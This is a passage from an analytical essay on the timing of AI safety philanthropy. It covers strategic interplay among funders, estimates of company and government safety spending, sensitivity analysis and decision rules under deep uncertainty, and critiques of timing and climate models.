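The calculation above treats other people's spending as fixed. Trammell objected on the EA Forum that a funder who controls only part of the AI safety budget is in a strategic game with the other funders, who may change their plans when she changes hers. He added that realistic details quickly make such games too hard to solve, so the single-funder model might still be the better guide.

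Suppose Ann and Ben each have $100 million, nobody has done any research yet, and savings double between the early and late dates. With logarithmic returns, a funder who controls all the money should save a share of 1 − 2p, where p is the chance that AI arrives early. Ann puts that chance at 40%, so on her own she would save 20%. Ben puts it at 20%, so on his own he would save 60%.

Ann wants them to save $40 million of their joint $200 million, and Ben wants them to save $120 million. If Ben is going to save more than $40 million, Ann has no reason to save anything, so she spends her whole $100 million now. Because her spending covers the early case, Ben can save all of his money, which is still $20 million less than he wanted them to save. If he ignored her and spent 40% of his money now, as the single-funder model advises, he would by his own estimate do as much harm as losing 4.6% of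 their joint budget, which is about $9 million, or nearly a tenth of his own money.

In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) found the same split in a model where funders differ in patience. In the simplest cases, patient funders spend nothing early and impatient ones spend nothing late. He says impatient funders have a "first-mover advantage". A patient funder's gain from acting patiently typically grows without limit as their share of the starting money shrinks, but this requires a long future. With a deadline five or fifteen years away, the gain is more like Ben's $9 million.

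Cook replied that he had started the project with s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) in mind, and that this field has roughly one large funder. He accepted that the assumption of one large actor fits existential risk less well, but thought it was still a good enough approximation because the funders share a goal and their work probably doesn't change what AI companies do very much.

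Ann and Ben share a goal and differ only about dates, but they still split the work. Together they save $100 million, which is close to what a single funder would choose. Someone who controlled all $200 million and held their average belief of 30% would save $80 million, and would estimate that saving $100 million instead makes the outcome only 0.6% worse. Cook's approximation therefore works much better for advising the whole community than for advising one donor in it.

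Cook's other reason is harder to check. In 2022 he was fairly sure that companies weren't shifting effort from safety to capabilities in response to outside safety work, but companies were much smaller then and had less safety spending to cut. If a company cut its own safety budget by 50 cents for every dollar that donors gave, donations would do half as much good as they seem to.

### What companies and governments spend now

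The clearest government figure is for the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year for the following four years, to 2029/30, to maintain current operations. Those four years of funding are 0.4% of the department's research budget for the period. The department may move money between programmes, but the plan provides no evidence that this government will spend far more on the institute later.

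Companies rarely publish comparable figures. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. If half to three quarters of that goes to research and development, safety work's 6% share is worth $1.2 to $1.8 billion a year, more than ten times the British institute's budget.

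That estimate multiplies one week's share by another period's spending, and it leaves out salaries. The share is also a poor measure of effort. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model. Headcounts might be a better measure, but they look small too. Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) estimated that everyone working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

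Finke, in *how much of ai labs research is safety*, had an AI model classify 378 publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind from their titles, and found that Anthropic's safety share had fallen while OpenAI's had risen. Readers pointed out that he had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and that companies seldom publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Because that research is missing from the count, outsiders can't work out what share of a company's research is on safety.

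Forecasts of future spending are less certain still. If Anthropic kept safety's share of its compute at 6% and its compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, its safety compute would cost around $24 billion a year within two years. But that share may change, and Anthropic expects the numbers in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to change if companies agree to slow down together. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate such a slowdown with a company that cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20%. After the cut, 51% of its compute goes to customers and 29% to everything else, including safety.

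Pledges are a weak guide to future spending. In 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence, over four years. Josh You finds that OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling every year. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 level is only about 0.7% of the 2026 level, so OpenAI could keep its promise while spending a tiny share of its compute on alignment. The Future of Life Institute found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

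A much larger commitment could matter a great deal if companies kept it. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) extends his model of the takeoff period to ask who should give up compute for safety. In his scenario, redirecting to safety 11.5% of the services that customers would otherwise receive during takeoff cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The company's best plan is to do most of the extra safety work early in takeoff, when more of the danger is still ahead. A donor who trusts a company to do this has less reason to save for takeoff.

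### Which spending counts

The totals for other people's spending should include only relevant work. Cotton-Barratt asked his colleagues to weight resources by relevance, so that a dollar spent on half-relevant work counts as 50 cents. For a donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe, work is relevant if it will still reduce the risk of catastrophe when transformative AI arrives. Other people's work crowds out hers only if it does something she would otherwise have paid for.

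OpenAI's spending on monitoring is hard to classify. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also paused some frontier training. Monitoring may prevent an accident this year, but most of the money goes to checking models that the company will soon replace. What its staff learn about catching bad behaviour will stay useful for longer. A donor who funds research should probably count that learning and leave out most of the compute.

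Gan notes that safety research is also hard to separate from capability research, and some of it makes AI more capable. One reader of Finke's analysis argued that none of the companies' safety work could prevent human extinction and that the world would be slightly safer without their safety teams, which amounts to giving that work a relevance weight just below zero.

The weight can determine when a donor should spend. Suppose donors and governments spend a steady $700 million a year, all of it relevant, and companies spend $10 billion on safety by year 5 and $100 billion by year 15. If the early date has a 20% chance and savings double, the break-even ratio is again four.

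| Relevance of company work | Relevant total by year 5 | Relevant total by year 15 | Ratio | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $13.5 billion | $110.5 billion | 8.2 | spend now |
| 10% | $4.5 billion | $20.5 billion | 4.6 | spend now |
| 5% | $4.0 billion | $15.5 billion | 3.9 | save, but only just |
| 0% | $3.5 billion | $10.5 billion | 3.0 | save |

Whether a donor should give now or save depends on how much weight she gives to work by AI companies, and the answer changes at a weight of about 6%. A donor who thinks this work is useless should save, because she expects much less useful spending by others later. A dollar spent now is also worth six times as much to her as to a donor who counts all company work in full.

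Donors with the same timelines can reasonably give different weights to other funders' future spending. A donor who funds research on detecting deception, which AI companies also do, should count much of the companies' spending and give soon. A donor who supports independent policy groups can leave most of it out, because groups funded by the companies would not be independent of them.

Cook and Corlouer suggest that funders might try to increase outside research so much that the timing of their own funding no longer matters. On the estimates above, raising Anthropic's safety share by one percentage point would redirect $200 to $300 million of compute a year to safety. Even if only a tenth of that were relevant, the change would be worth $20 to $30 million a year to a donor who achieved it.

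## Varying all inputs at once and choosing under deep uncertainty

The weight a donor gives to companies' safety work can decide whether she should spend or save, but the 6% threshold holds only if savings double and early arrival has a 20% chance. Like this one, most of the tests so far vary one input and hold the others at a best guess. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, reviewed highly cited papers from many fields and found that this practice is common and leaves most combinations of inputs untested.

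Their argument treats the plausible values as a cube with one dimension for each input and the best guesses at its centre. Varying one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so every tested point lies inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube. With three inputs that sphere fills about half the cube, and with ten it fills a quarter of one percent. For Cook and Corlouer's model, which has 40 or so inputs, it would fill about 3 parts in 10²¹. These figures exaggerate the problem because many corners are implausible, but a funder can easily be wrong about two or three inputs at once.

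Cook and Corlouer's grid of spending rates shows how changing one input at a time can mislead. Suppose they had started from medium safety difficulty and a 2040 median, where the best rate is 12%. Changing only one input, easy safety raises the rate to 18%, hard safety lowers it to 8%, and a 2030 median raises it to 30%. Adding these changes together gives a predicted rate of 36% for easy safety with a 2030 median and 26% for hard safety with a 2030 median. The actual rates in the grid are 25% and 35%, nearly the reverse. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that changing two inputs together has a different effect from the sum of changing each alone.

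Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why modellers keep testing one input at a time. Modellers can easily see what caused each change, and they feel comfortable near their best guess. Varying all inputs at once may also produce a range of results so wide that the client would rather not see it.

### Monte Carlo sampling and shares of variance

In a Monte Carlo simulation, the modeller gives each input a probability distribution, then runs the model many times, drawing new values from the distributions for each run. The results also form a distribution, and she can examine how much of its spread comes from each input.

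Varying all the inputs at once is simple in Cotton-Barratt's first model, which only multiplies three ratios: probability, relevance and resources. This illustration gives each ratio a log-normal distribution around its median estimate, wide enough that 90% of the draws span the same factor as his colleagues' guesses. AI-soon work comes out ahead in 82% of draws. The middle 90% of results run from 0.4 to 27, with a median of 3.3. The median alone would not show that the answer reverses in about one draw in six.

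The usual way to divide up the spread is with Sobol' indices. For a result Y and an input X, the first-order index is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

This is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of X. The total index adds every interaction that involves X:

T = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except X]) / Var(Y)

*Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) notes that one-way tests need little computation but can't detect interactions, while Sobol' indices can detect them but need much more computation. Cotton-Barratt's model is simple enough to analyse without a computer. Taking logarithms turns his product into a sum, which has no interactions, so each input's share of the variance is proportional to the square of its spread.

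| Input | Range of guesses | Share of variance, logged result | First-order index, unlogged result | Total index, unlogged result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.17–1.7 | 30% | 15% | 48% |
| Relevance, soon to later | 0.5–3 | 18% | 8% | 32% |
| Resources, later to soon | 1.4–30 | 52% | 33% | 72% |

The resource ratio accounts for about half the variance of the logged result. Without logarithms, the first-order indices add up to 56%. The other 44% comes from interactions, since a high resource ratio matters more when the probability ratio is also high. The total indices add up to more than 100% because they count each interaction once for every input involved. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) points out that total indices also don't show which inputs interact.

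Five guesses are a weak basis for these shares. Without one colleague's guess of 1.4 for the resource ratio, the lowest guess would be 5, the resource share would fall from 52% to 27%, and probability would become the largest source of variance, at 45%. The range of people's best guesses is also a poor measure of how unsure each of them was.

The calculation also treats the inputs as independent. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) gives independence as a condition for the usual relation between first-order and total indices. Cotton-Barratt's inputs probably aren't independent. Someone who expects AI late may also expect governments to spend heavily before it arrives. A low probability ratio would then come with a high resource ratio, and the two would partly cancel out. This dependence is a good reason to build the joint distribution he planned.

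The simulation can also vary the choice of model. If each draw uses one of Cotton-Barratt's two models with equal probability, AI-soon work comes out ahead in 58% of draws, and the choice of model accounts for a third of the variance in the logarithm of the result, more than any single input does.

Averaging a simulated ratio can mislead because the result depends on which value is the denominator. In the first model, the ratio of AI-soon value to AI-later value averages 7.5, but averaging the inverse ratio over the same draws makes AI-soon work seem only 1.4 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt warned in a footnote that people should compare the expected values of the two kinds of work rather than take the expected value of their ratio.

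### What better estimates would be worth

An input can cause a lot of variance in the results without affecting what anyone should do. Its share of the variance is therefore a poor guide to its value of information, which is the expected gain from learning the input's true value before choosing.

Suppose a donor must put her money into one of the two kinds of work. If AI-soon work has a value of 1, the probability ratio stays at 0.22, and the 25 combinations of relevance and resource guesses are equally likely, AI-later work is worth 0.90 on average, so she should choose AI-soon work. However, AI-later work is better in six of the 25 combinations, sometimes by a lot.

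Learning both ratios before choosing would raise the expected value of her choice by 42%. Learning only the resource ratio would raise it by 38%, and learning only the relevance ratio by 20%. But if she already knew that the resource ratio was 10, learning the relevance ratio would add nothing, because AI-soon work is the better choice at every relevance ratio her advisers guessed. Whether a question is worth studying can depend on what else is uncertain, and testing one input at a time cannot show this.

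The 42% figure assumes that all the uncertainty is in the value of AI-later work. If AI-later work instead has a known value of 1 and AI-soon work is the uncertain option, the same 25 combinations make full information worth only 3%. AI-soon work then has such a high average value that the donor loses little in the cases where she chose wrongly. A study costing as much as Cotton-Barratt's $119,670 grant, paid for out of the donor's own budget, would pay for itself on a budget of about $0.4 million under the first assumption and nearly $5 million under the second. Both figures assume that the study gives perfect answers, so a real study would need a larger budget to justify it.

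### Cook's simulation

On 29 November 2022, Cook added a Monte Carlo simulation to Cook and Corlouer's essay, with distributions for nearly all the inputs of the main model. In the simulation, a funder who has to spend the same share of her capital every year does best to spend 4 to 6%. If she can change the share once, in 2030, it is best to spend about 8% a year before then and about 6% afterwards. In the essay's intermediate case, which used single best guesses, the best rate was about 12% a year this decade.

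It would be easy to conclude that uncertainty is a reason to spend half as fast. But several other things changed between the two exercises:

- The simulation included a fire alarm, with the same returns to spending after it as before.
- It drew returns on savings at random, so capital could shrink.
- It split all spending equally between research and influence.
- It compared a few simple schedules, while the 12% is an average over a schedule that could vary every year.

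The last difference alone could explain much of the gap. Someone who spends 12% of her savings a year while they earn 8.5% will lose half her capital in about 20 years. That is fine if she can spend more slowly later, but a fixed rate has to work in 2045 as well as in 2025. The fire alarm may also have lowered the rate.

The simulation probably varied the inputs over much wider ranges than the essay's earlier tests. Cook's 90% range for the research exponent runs from 0.1 to 0.6, while the one-at-a-time test went only from 0.15 to 0.45. He was even less sure how past research affects the cost of new research. At one end of his range, doubling the stock of research lets each new dollar buy twice as much research, and at the other end each dollar buys 65% less. The earlier test covered less than half of that range.

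Cook warned that he had used few samples and that more would give more reliable results. If one spending rate beats another by 0.002 on average, and the difference varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 0.03, the standard error after 100 draws is 0.003, which is larger than the difference itself. It takes 900 draws to reduce the standard error to half the difference. One would expect the best fixed rate to lie between the best rates for the two periods, 8% and 6%, but it is 6% or less. This could be a real effect, since spending early leaves less to spend later, or it could be noise.

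Cook concluded that the movement was spending too slowly. But without FTX, the spending rate is about 4.2%. That is already within his range for a fixed schedule, though only about half of the 8% he recommends until 2030.

### When nobody can supply the probabilities

Cook presents his results as robust spending policies, but the simulation depends on probability distributions he chose. A funder may feel she has no good basis for choosing any distribution. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) discuss this situation as deep uncertainty, where people can list the possibilities but can't say how likely each one is, or can't even list them.

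The table shows three ways a funder could time her spending. The payoffs are invented, and each is the number of percentage points by which she lowers the risk of catastrophe. A policy's regret in a scenario is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that scenario.

| Policy | AI in 5 years | AI in 15 years | AI in 30 years | Expected value | Largest regret | Scenarios with at least 5 points |
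|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend now | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6.2 | 9 | 3 |
| Spread evenly | 4 | 8 | 9 | 7.6 | 5 | 2 |
| Save | 1 | 7 | 14 | 8.6 | 8 | 2 |

To find the expected value of each option, the funder weights its payoffs by their probabilities. With a 20% chance of AI in 5 years and 40% for each later date, she should save. If the two later dates stay equally likely, saving remains best until the chance of early arrival reaches 38%, when spending now becomes best.

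Minimax regret uses no probabilities. It picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here means spreading the money evenly. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule in 1951. One advantage is that a scenario where every policy does badly doesn't dominate the choice, because nobody could have done much better there. A disadvantage is that adding an option the rule rejects can change which of the others it picks. For example, a crash programme might be worth 14 points if AI comes in 5 years and nothing otherwise. Its largest regret is 14, so the rule rejects it. But including it raises the largest regret of spreading evenly to 10, while that of spending everything immediately stays at 9, so the rule now picks spending everything immediately.

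*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that gives a good enough result under the widest set of circumstances. If 5 points is good enough, the funder should spend now, because that is the only policy that reaches 5 points in all three scenarios. If 4 points is enough, spreading evenly does just as well, and if she wants 7 points, spending now is the worst of the three policies. The best policy therefore depends heavily on the threshold she chooses.

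Mogensen and Thorstad examine the case for this last rule. Its appeal comes from the worry that a policy that is optimal on a best guess at the probabilities may be terrible on another set that the evidence doesn't exclude. They contrast this with the philosopher John Broome's advice to do our best with the probabilities and then maximise expected value anyway.

Mogensen and Thorstad raise two difficulties. One is that counting the scenarios in which a policy does well looks a lot like giving each scenario the same probability, although the rule is meant for people who have no probabilities. Suppose the funder's threshold is 6 points. All three policies reach it in two scenarios out of three. If she splits the last scenario into "30 years" and "40 years" with the same payoffs, spreading and saving succeed in three out of four, while spending now still succeeds in two, even though only her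 description of the future has changed. Mogensen and Thorstad think this objection may have an answer.

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a robust choice should aim for "good enough" at all. An older rule, Martin Starr's domain criterion, picks the policy that is best on the largest share of all possible sets of probabilities. In the table, saving is best on 49%, spending now on 37% and spreading evenly on 14%. This rule is robust, but it conflicts with satisficing because it counts only where a policy is best, not where it is good enough. They suggest that approval voting could help to defend satisficing, with each scenario counting as a vote for every policy that does well enough in it.

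They also doubt that anyone can justify these methods by their track record. Long-term policies take decades to show results, so there is little evidence yet about which method works best. This is especially true of existential risk, where nobody can compare outcomes afterwards.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, is a procedure for improving the list of options. They write that it "does not determine the best strategy." Analysts run a model over a very large number of possible futures, look for the conditions under which each policy fails, and use what they find to design better policies, which they then test.

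Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early use of the method, a 2000 study of climate policy by David Robalino and Lempert that compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and the two together. A search algorithm picked 1,611 combinations of inputs to represent all the plausible ones, and the analysts then identified the five inputs that mattered most for the decision. They measured each policy's regret in each future. The tax and subsidy together could beat the tax alone if people's preferences differed and the new technology became cheaper or better understood with use. The analysts also mapped which probabilities would favour each policy, so readers could see which policy their own beliefs supported without having to defend an exact probability. They then searched the full range of inputs for counterexamples.

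In the funder's table, saving fails only if AI comes in 5 years. She might therefore try a fourth policy of spending half now, saving the rest, and releasing it quickly if AI systems pass certain tests. Suppose this would be worth 6, 8 and 10 points in the three scenarios. It scores at least 5 points in all of them, its largest regret is 4, and its expected value is 8.4, almost as high as saving's. It is best or nearly best under every rule.

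The next step is to look for what would make the new policy fail, such as a warning that comes too late. If she can't spend the saved half in time, the early payoff drops to 3 points and the policy is no longer good enough in every scenario. The important question has therefore shifted from dates to whether the warning will leave her enough time.

### A rule fixed before the facts are known

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan applied minimax regret to the takeoff period, using his earlier paper's model of a company dividing its computing power. A regulator has to set the shares for safety research, capability research and customers before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan considered 13 possibilities, which differ in, among other things, how productive safety research is and how well its results carry over to stronger models.

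In the ten cases where safety research doesn't also make AI more capable, the best fixed rule is never more than 0.28 percentage points worse than the best rule of the same kind chosen with full knowledge. When Gan also varied the model's other parameters, the gap was at most 1.13 points. For example, if safety research is a quarter as productive as expected, the risk of catastrophe under one of the fixed rules is 97% instead of 58%, but a regulator who had known this in advance would have chosen the same rule.

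In Gan's earlier paper, whether a regulator could meet both a risk ceiling and a deadline depended on this same unmeasured productivity of safety research. Here it hardly matters, because the regulator only seeks the lowest risk within a fixed limit on lost customer services. The services customers lose under a rule don't depend on research productivity, and the ranking of the rules mostly doesn't either.

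The exception is safety research that also speeds up capability research. A regulator who knew about this spillover could support more safety work, and not knowing about it causes a regret of up to 5.9 points in Gan's main case. Learning in advance whether there is spillover would remove this regret, but learning whether productivity is low would not reduce it. A funder who followed this result would study how safety research affects capabilities before measuring how much risk it removes.

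A rule with low regret can still leave a high risk of catastrophe. If the danger continues after takeoff, the same fixed rule leaves a 99% risk of catastrophe but has zero regret, because no other rule of its kind does better. Gan also notes that differences in probability shrink when all the probabilities are close to one, so measuring regret by the underlying hazard could rank the rules differently.

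The fixed rules keep each share constant, but Gan finds that changing the shares over time reduces the risk more. With the same budget for lost services, a constant safety share of 14.8% cuts the risk from 75% to 58%, while a rule that starts with 26% on safety and drops to 5% three tenths of the way to top-expert AI cuts it to 52%. The twelve-step schedule behind Gan's 51% figure is only one percentage point better, so one well-timed switch provides most of the benefit of changing the shares over time.

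Early safety work protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less from it because computing power is scarcer and models are worse at the start. Later work would be better only if safety research became more than 3.2 times as productive during takeoff. The case for starting early also assumes that danger ends with takeoff and that learning depends on safety's share of computing power. If learning also grows with total computing power, the advantage of starting early is smaller.

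Gan also asks whether the computing power should come from capability research or from customers. Taking it from capability research delays the finished AI and everything customers would gain from it. Taking it from customers reduces the services they get now. In the main scenario, taking it from customers does less harm if they will get more than 63.5% of computing power after takeoff. Below that funding threshold, taking it from capability research does less harm. The threshold depends heavily on three inputs: how much a cut in capability research delays progress, how much extra learning comes from safety compute, and how quickly additional services lose value to customers.

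| Change from the main scenario | Funding threshold |
|---|---|
| Capability research has 65% of computing power instead of 50%, so a cut causes less delay | 97% |
| Research speed is proportional to computing power, so a cut causes more delay | 41% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, instead of half | 116% |
| Extra services lose value faster (fourth root instead of square root) | 240% |
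| Extra services lose value more slowly (power of 0.75) | 43% |
| Takeoff lasts 9 or 36 months instead of 18 | 61% |
| Risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75% | 63.5% |

A threshold above 100% means that capability research should contribute no matter how much customers will get later. The risk of catastrophe, probably the input people argue about most, doesn't affect who should pay.

Gan's answer depends heavily on how the company divides its computing power, which can change within a year. The answer switches to capability research once research has more than 64% of computing power, regardless of what customers will get later. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 62% of its compute spending in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those figures include free users and internal use, so the research share could still be below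 64%. Gan changed these inputs one at a time, so the results don't show how they interact.

### Planning without a settled date

Sarma and colleagues take a similar approach to AGI forecasts in their 2026 review for RAND. They advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, rather than look for a single date to optimise around. They recommend preparing for an early arrival of AGI the way defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without waiting for an agreed probability.

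Different decisions can then wait for different evidence. Investment in innovation should continue whatever people believe about timelines. Help for displaced workers can start once there are signs of displacement in the labour market. Safety and security measures should depend on what AI systems can do and whether this changes existing risks, such as the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. The review also recommends that forecasters make conditional forecasts, such as how the expected date would change under a particular policy, because an official can't tell from a bare 20% chance whether anything she does would help.

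To keep such plans current, Sarma and colleagues want governments to name in advance the events that would make them reconsider, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, or AI systems doing more than half of AI research. The first may happen soon. If METR's trend continues, in about six months public models will complete software tasks of two working weeks half the time. A trigger that close is useful only if the plan is ready, and the review concedes that if AGI arrives within one to four years, events may overtake much of the preparation it describes.

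The review also says that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that help in easier ones. If this is true of AI, it supports Greenblatt's view that work for short timelines transfers well to long ones. But the review bases this claim on general experience, and Ord's example of export controls shows that such work doesn't always transfer.

In Google DeepMind's technical safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say that they are highly uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, whose safety measures the company could put in place quickly whenever it needed them. In practice they favour measures that fit easily into how companies train models today, such as better oversight during training and monitoring of models in use.

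This protects the company in the early scenario but leaves it less prepared for the later ones. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. They also leave some problems for future work, including new risks from superintelligence. If AI takes another 20 years and everyone has followed the same plan, the slower research will have started late. A single company can reasonably follow this plan if others take up the slower work. Ord similarly recommends that people specialise in different horizons.

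Although Shah and colleagues allow for very fast progress, their plan also assumes that AI capabilities won't jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them. The company could then test its safety measures on each generation of models before the next one arrives. If a large jump did happen, measures designed for current systems might fail however quickly the company applied them.

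## Do the models mostly restate their assumptions?

Shah and colleagues state the assumption behind their plan in a sentence, so a reader can accept or reject it. In a formal model, the assumptions are in the equations and inputs, where readers can easily mistake them for findings. One EA Forum commenter said of an AI forecast that people who rejected its starting assumptions would still reject them after seeing the model, but that writing them down was useful anyway.

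The criticism that timing models only restate their assumptions combines three claims: the form of the equations determines the direction of the answer, freely chosen inputs determine its size, and no data constrain the equations or the inputs. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model can have well-measured inputs but an arbitrary equation, or the reverse.

### Equations that decide the direction

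In Cotton-Barratt's first model, returns are logarithmic, so an extra unit of work is worth more in whichever scenario will have received less. This doesn't depend on the logarithm. If the chance of success grows as total work r to the power a, the scenario with less work gets a bonus of

(r(L) / r(S))^(1 − a)

where a = 0 gives the same bonus as the logarithm. The bonus is above 1 for every a below 1. Anyone who assumes diminishing returns has therefore already decided to give neglected early scenarios extra weight, before estimating anything.

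Whether the bonus is large enough depends on a. At the median estimates, probability and relevance multiply to 0.33 and the resource ratio is 10, so AI-soon work comes out ahead only if a is below 0.52. Cotton-Barratt himself wrote that the logarithmic assumption "was doing quite a bit of work".

Gan shows how different equations can reverse a conclusion about timing. In growth models by Jones and by Aschenbrenner, a society moves resources towards safety as it gets richer, if extra consumption loses value fast enough. In Gan's model, a company should do most of its extra safety work early. He traces the difference to three assumptions of his own, none of which is a measurement: lost customer services count equally at every date, the danger ends when takeoff ends, and learning depends on safety's share of computing power rather than the amount.

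An extreme case comes from the forecast behind *AI 2027*. The computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined one of its curves for the length of task that AI can complete. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45 months

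so the length becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start. If AI in 2025 could only do tasks lasting a nanosecond, the curve would still give superhuman programmers before the end of 2029. The forecasters gave this curve only about 40% of the weight, and a later version of their model treats the 10% as uncertain.

### Inputs that decide the size

Cook guessed the 40 or so inputs in his and Corlouer's main model, and Corlouer didn't necessarily endorse the guesses. Some of them start from data. To estimate how much research already existed, Cook sorted Open Philanthropy's AI grants into roughly $132 million for research and $111 million for influence, assumed these grants made up two thirds of everyone's spending, and guessed that research spending had grown by 25% a year since 2005. For other inputs, such as the effect of past research on the cost of new research, he had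 only arguments. He chose a 10% chance of success if AGI arrived that year and a steepness of 0.15 for the success curve, without citing evidence for either.

Users can switch most features off, which leaves about eight numbers, but even a few inputs allow a lot of freedom. Suppose success rises in proportion to research, which doesn't make later research cheaper or dearer, and AI has a constant yearly chance h of arriving. With discount d, return on savings r and research exponent a, the best share of capital to spend each year is

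(h + d − a × r) / (1 − a)

A ten-year median makes h about 6.9%. At Cook's best guesses for the other inputs (d = 2%, a long-run return of 8.5% and a = 0.3), the best rate is 9.1% a year. His 90% ranges are 0.5 to 5% for d, 3 to 15% for the long-run return and 0.1 to 0.6 for a. A user who picks a = 0.6, the highest d and the lowest return gets 25%. A user who picks the same a with the lowest d and the highest return gets a negative rate, which means waiting another year is always better. Both users have the same AI timelines, use the same equations and stay within Cook's ranges.

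### What data can and cannot settle

The third claim is too strong. The starting capital in Cook and Corlouer's model came from published estimates of donors' wealth, and the collapse of FTX showed within three weeks that the figure was wrong. There is also data relevant to investment returns and the speed of AI progress.

But data on an input may not show which equation is right. Over its first 20 months, the accelerating curve in the *AI 2027* forecast averages one doubling every 3.6 months. METR reported the same pace in November 2026, although for tasks that AI completes half the time rather than the 80% used in the forecast. A steady exponential with that doubling time fits METR's figure equally well, but only the accelerating curve goes to infinity, about two years later.

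There are no data on the link between research and survival, because AGI has not yet arrived. Gan calls his numbers "a conditional scenario built from risk judgments", which also describes every success curve in this literature.

### Pindyck's criticism of climate models

Climate economists have argued about this problem for longer. Their integrated assessment models combine a climate model with an economic model, often to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by one more ton of carbon dioxide. The economist Pindyck (2013) concluded in *Climate Change Policy* that we learn "very little" from such models.

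Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, made the case at length. His main target was the damage function, the equation that turns a rise in temperature into lost output. He thought that neither theory nor data supported any particular equation for large rises. To illustrate, two equations could both give a 2% loss at 2°C, but at 6°C the loss would be 18% if damage grows with the square of warming and 54% if it grows with the cube.

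Pindyck also argued that Monte Carlo simulation can't fix this, because the modeller is attaching arbitrary distributions to an arbitrary equation. He had found that three plausible distributions with the same mean and variance implied very different amounts that people should pay to avoid warming. He thought the choice of model hardly mattered once someone had chosen a discount rate. William Nordhaus's estimate was $11 a ton, while Nicholas Stern's policies implied more than $200, mainly because Stern discounted the future less. A modeller who wants a strict or a lax policy can pick a rate that leads to it, and the result will look scientific even though it reflects the modeller's opinion.

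He did think simple models help people reason consistently and are useful for teaching. For policy, he proposed asking experts how likely a few catastrophic losses are and how much emissions would have to fall to prevent them, then doing a short calculation that anyone can follow.

Metcalf and Stock (2015), in *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, replied that American regulators need a number for the value of cutting carbon emissions. A court had already rejected a rule in which regulators set that value at zero because the estimates were too uncertain. Metcalf and Stock thought a panel of experts working without these models would be harder to check and easier to influence politically. They added that new research was improving the damage estimates. An earlier reply, Resources' *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon*, said that anyone could see the models' simplifications,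 and that Pindyck himself didn't regard ignorance as a reason to do nothing.

Later evidence supports part of Pindyck's criticism and weakens another part. Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, analysed 1,823 estimates from 147 studies. Discounting was the largest single source of variation, but it accounted for only 25% of the explained variation. Most of the rest came from model structure, such as whether warming slows economic growth permanently or only lowers output for a time. The choice of model therefore matters much more than Pindyck said, which makes his complaint about arbitrary equations more serious.

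### How much of it applies to timing models

The success curve has the same role in Cook and Corlouer's model as the damage function has in climate models, but the evidence for it is weaker. Each decade of warming gives economists new data on damage, but safety researchers may get no data on the whole curve until it is too late to use them. Metcalf and Stock's hope of steady improvement therefore mostly doesn't apply to the success curve.

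The point about Monte Carlo simulation does apply here. Cook drew nearly all his inputs at random but left the equations unchanged, so his range of 4 to 6% a year doesn't reflect any doubt about the S-shape. By 2018 Pindyck preferred a simple sensitivity test on the key inputs, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018). That would not be enough here either, because changing inputs one at a time misses interactions between them and leaves the equations unchanged.

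The discount rate matters less for AI than for climate, because the deadline is closer. Cutting the rate from 5% to 1% makes a benefit a century away worth 49 times as much, but a benefit 20 years away only 2.2 times as much.

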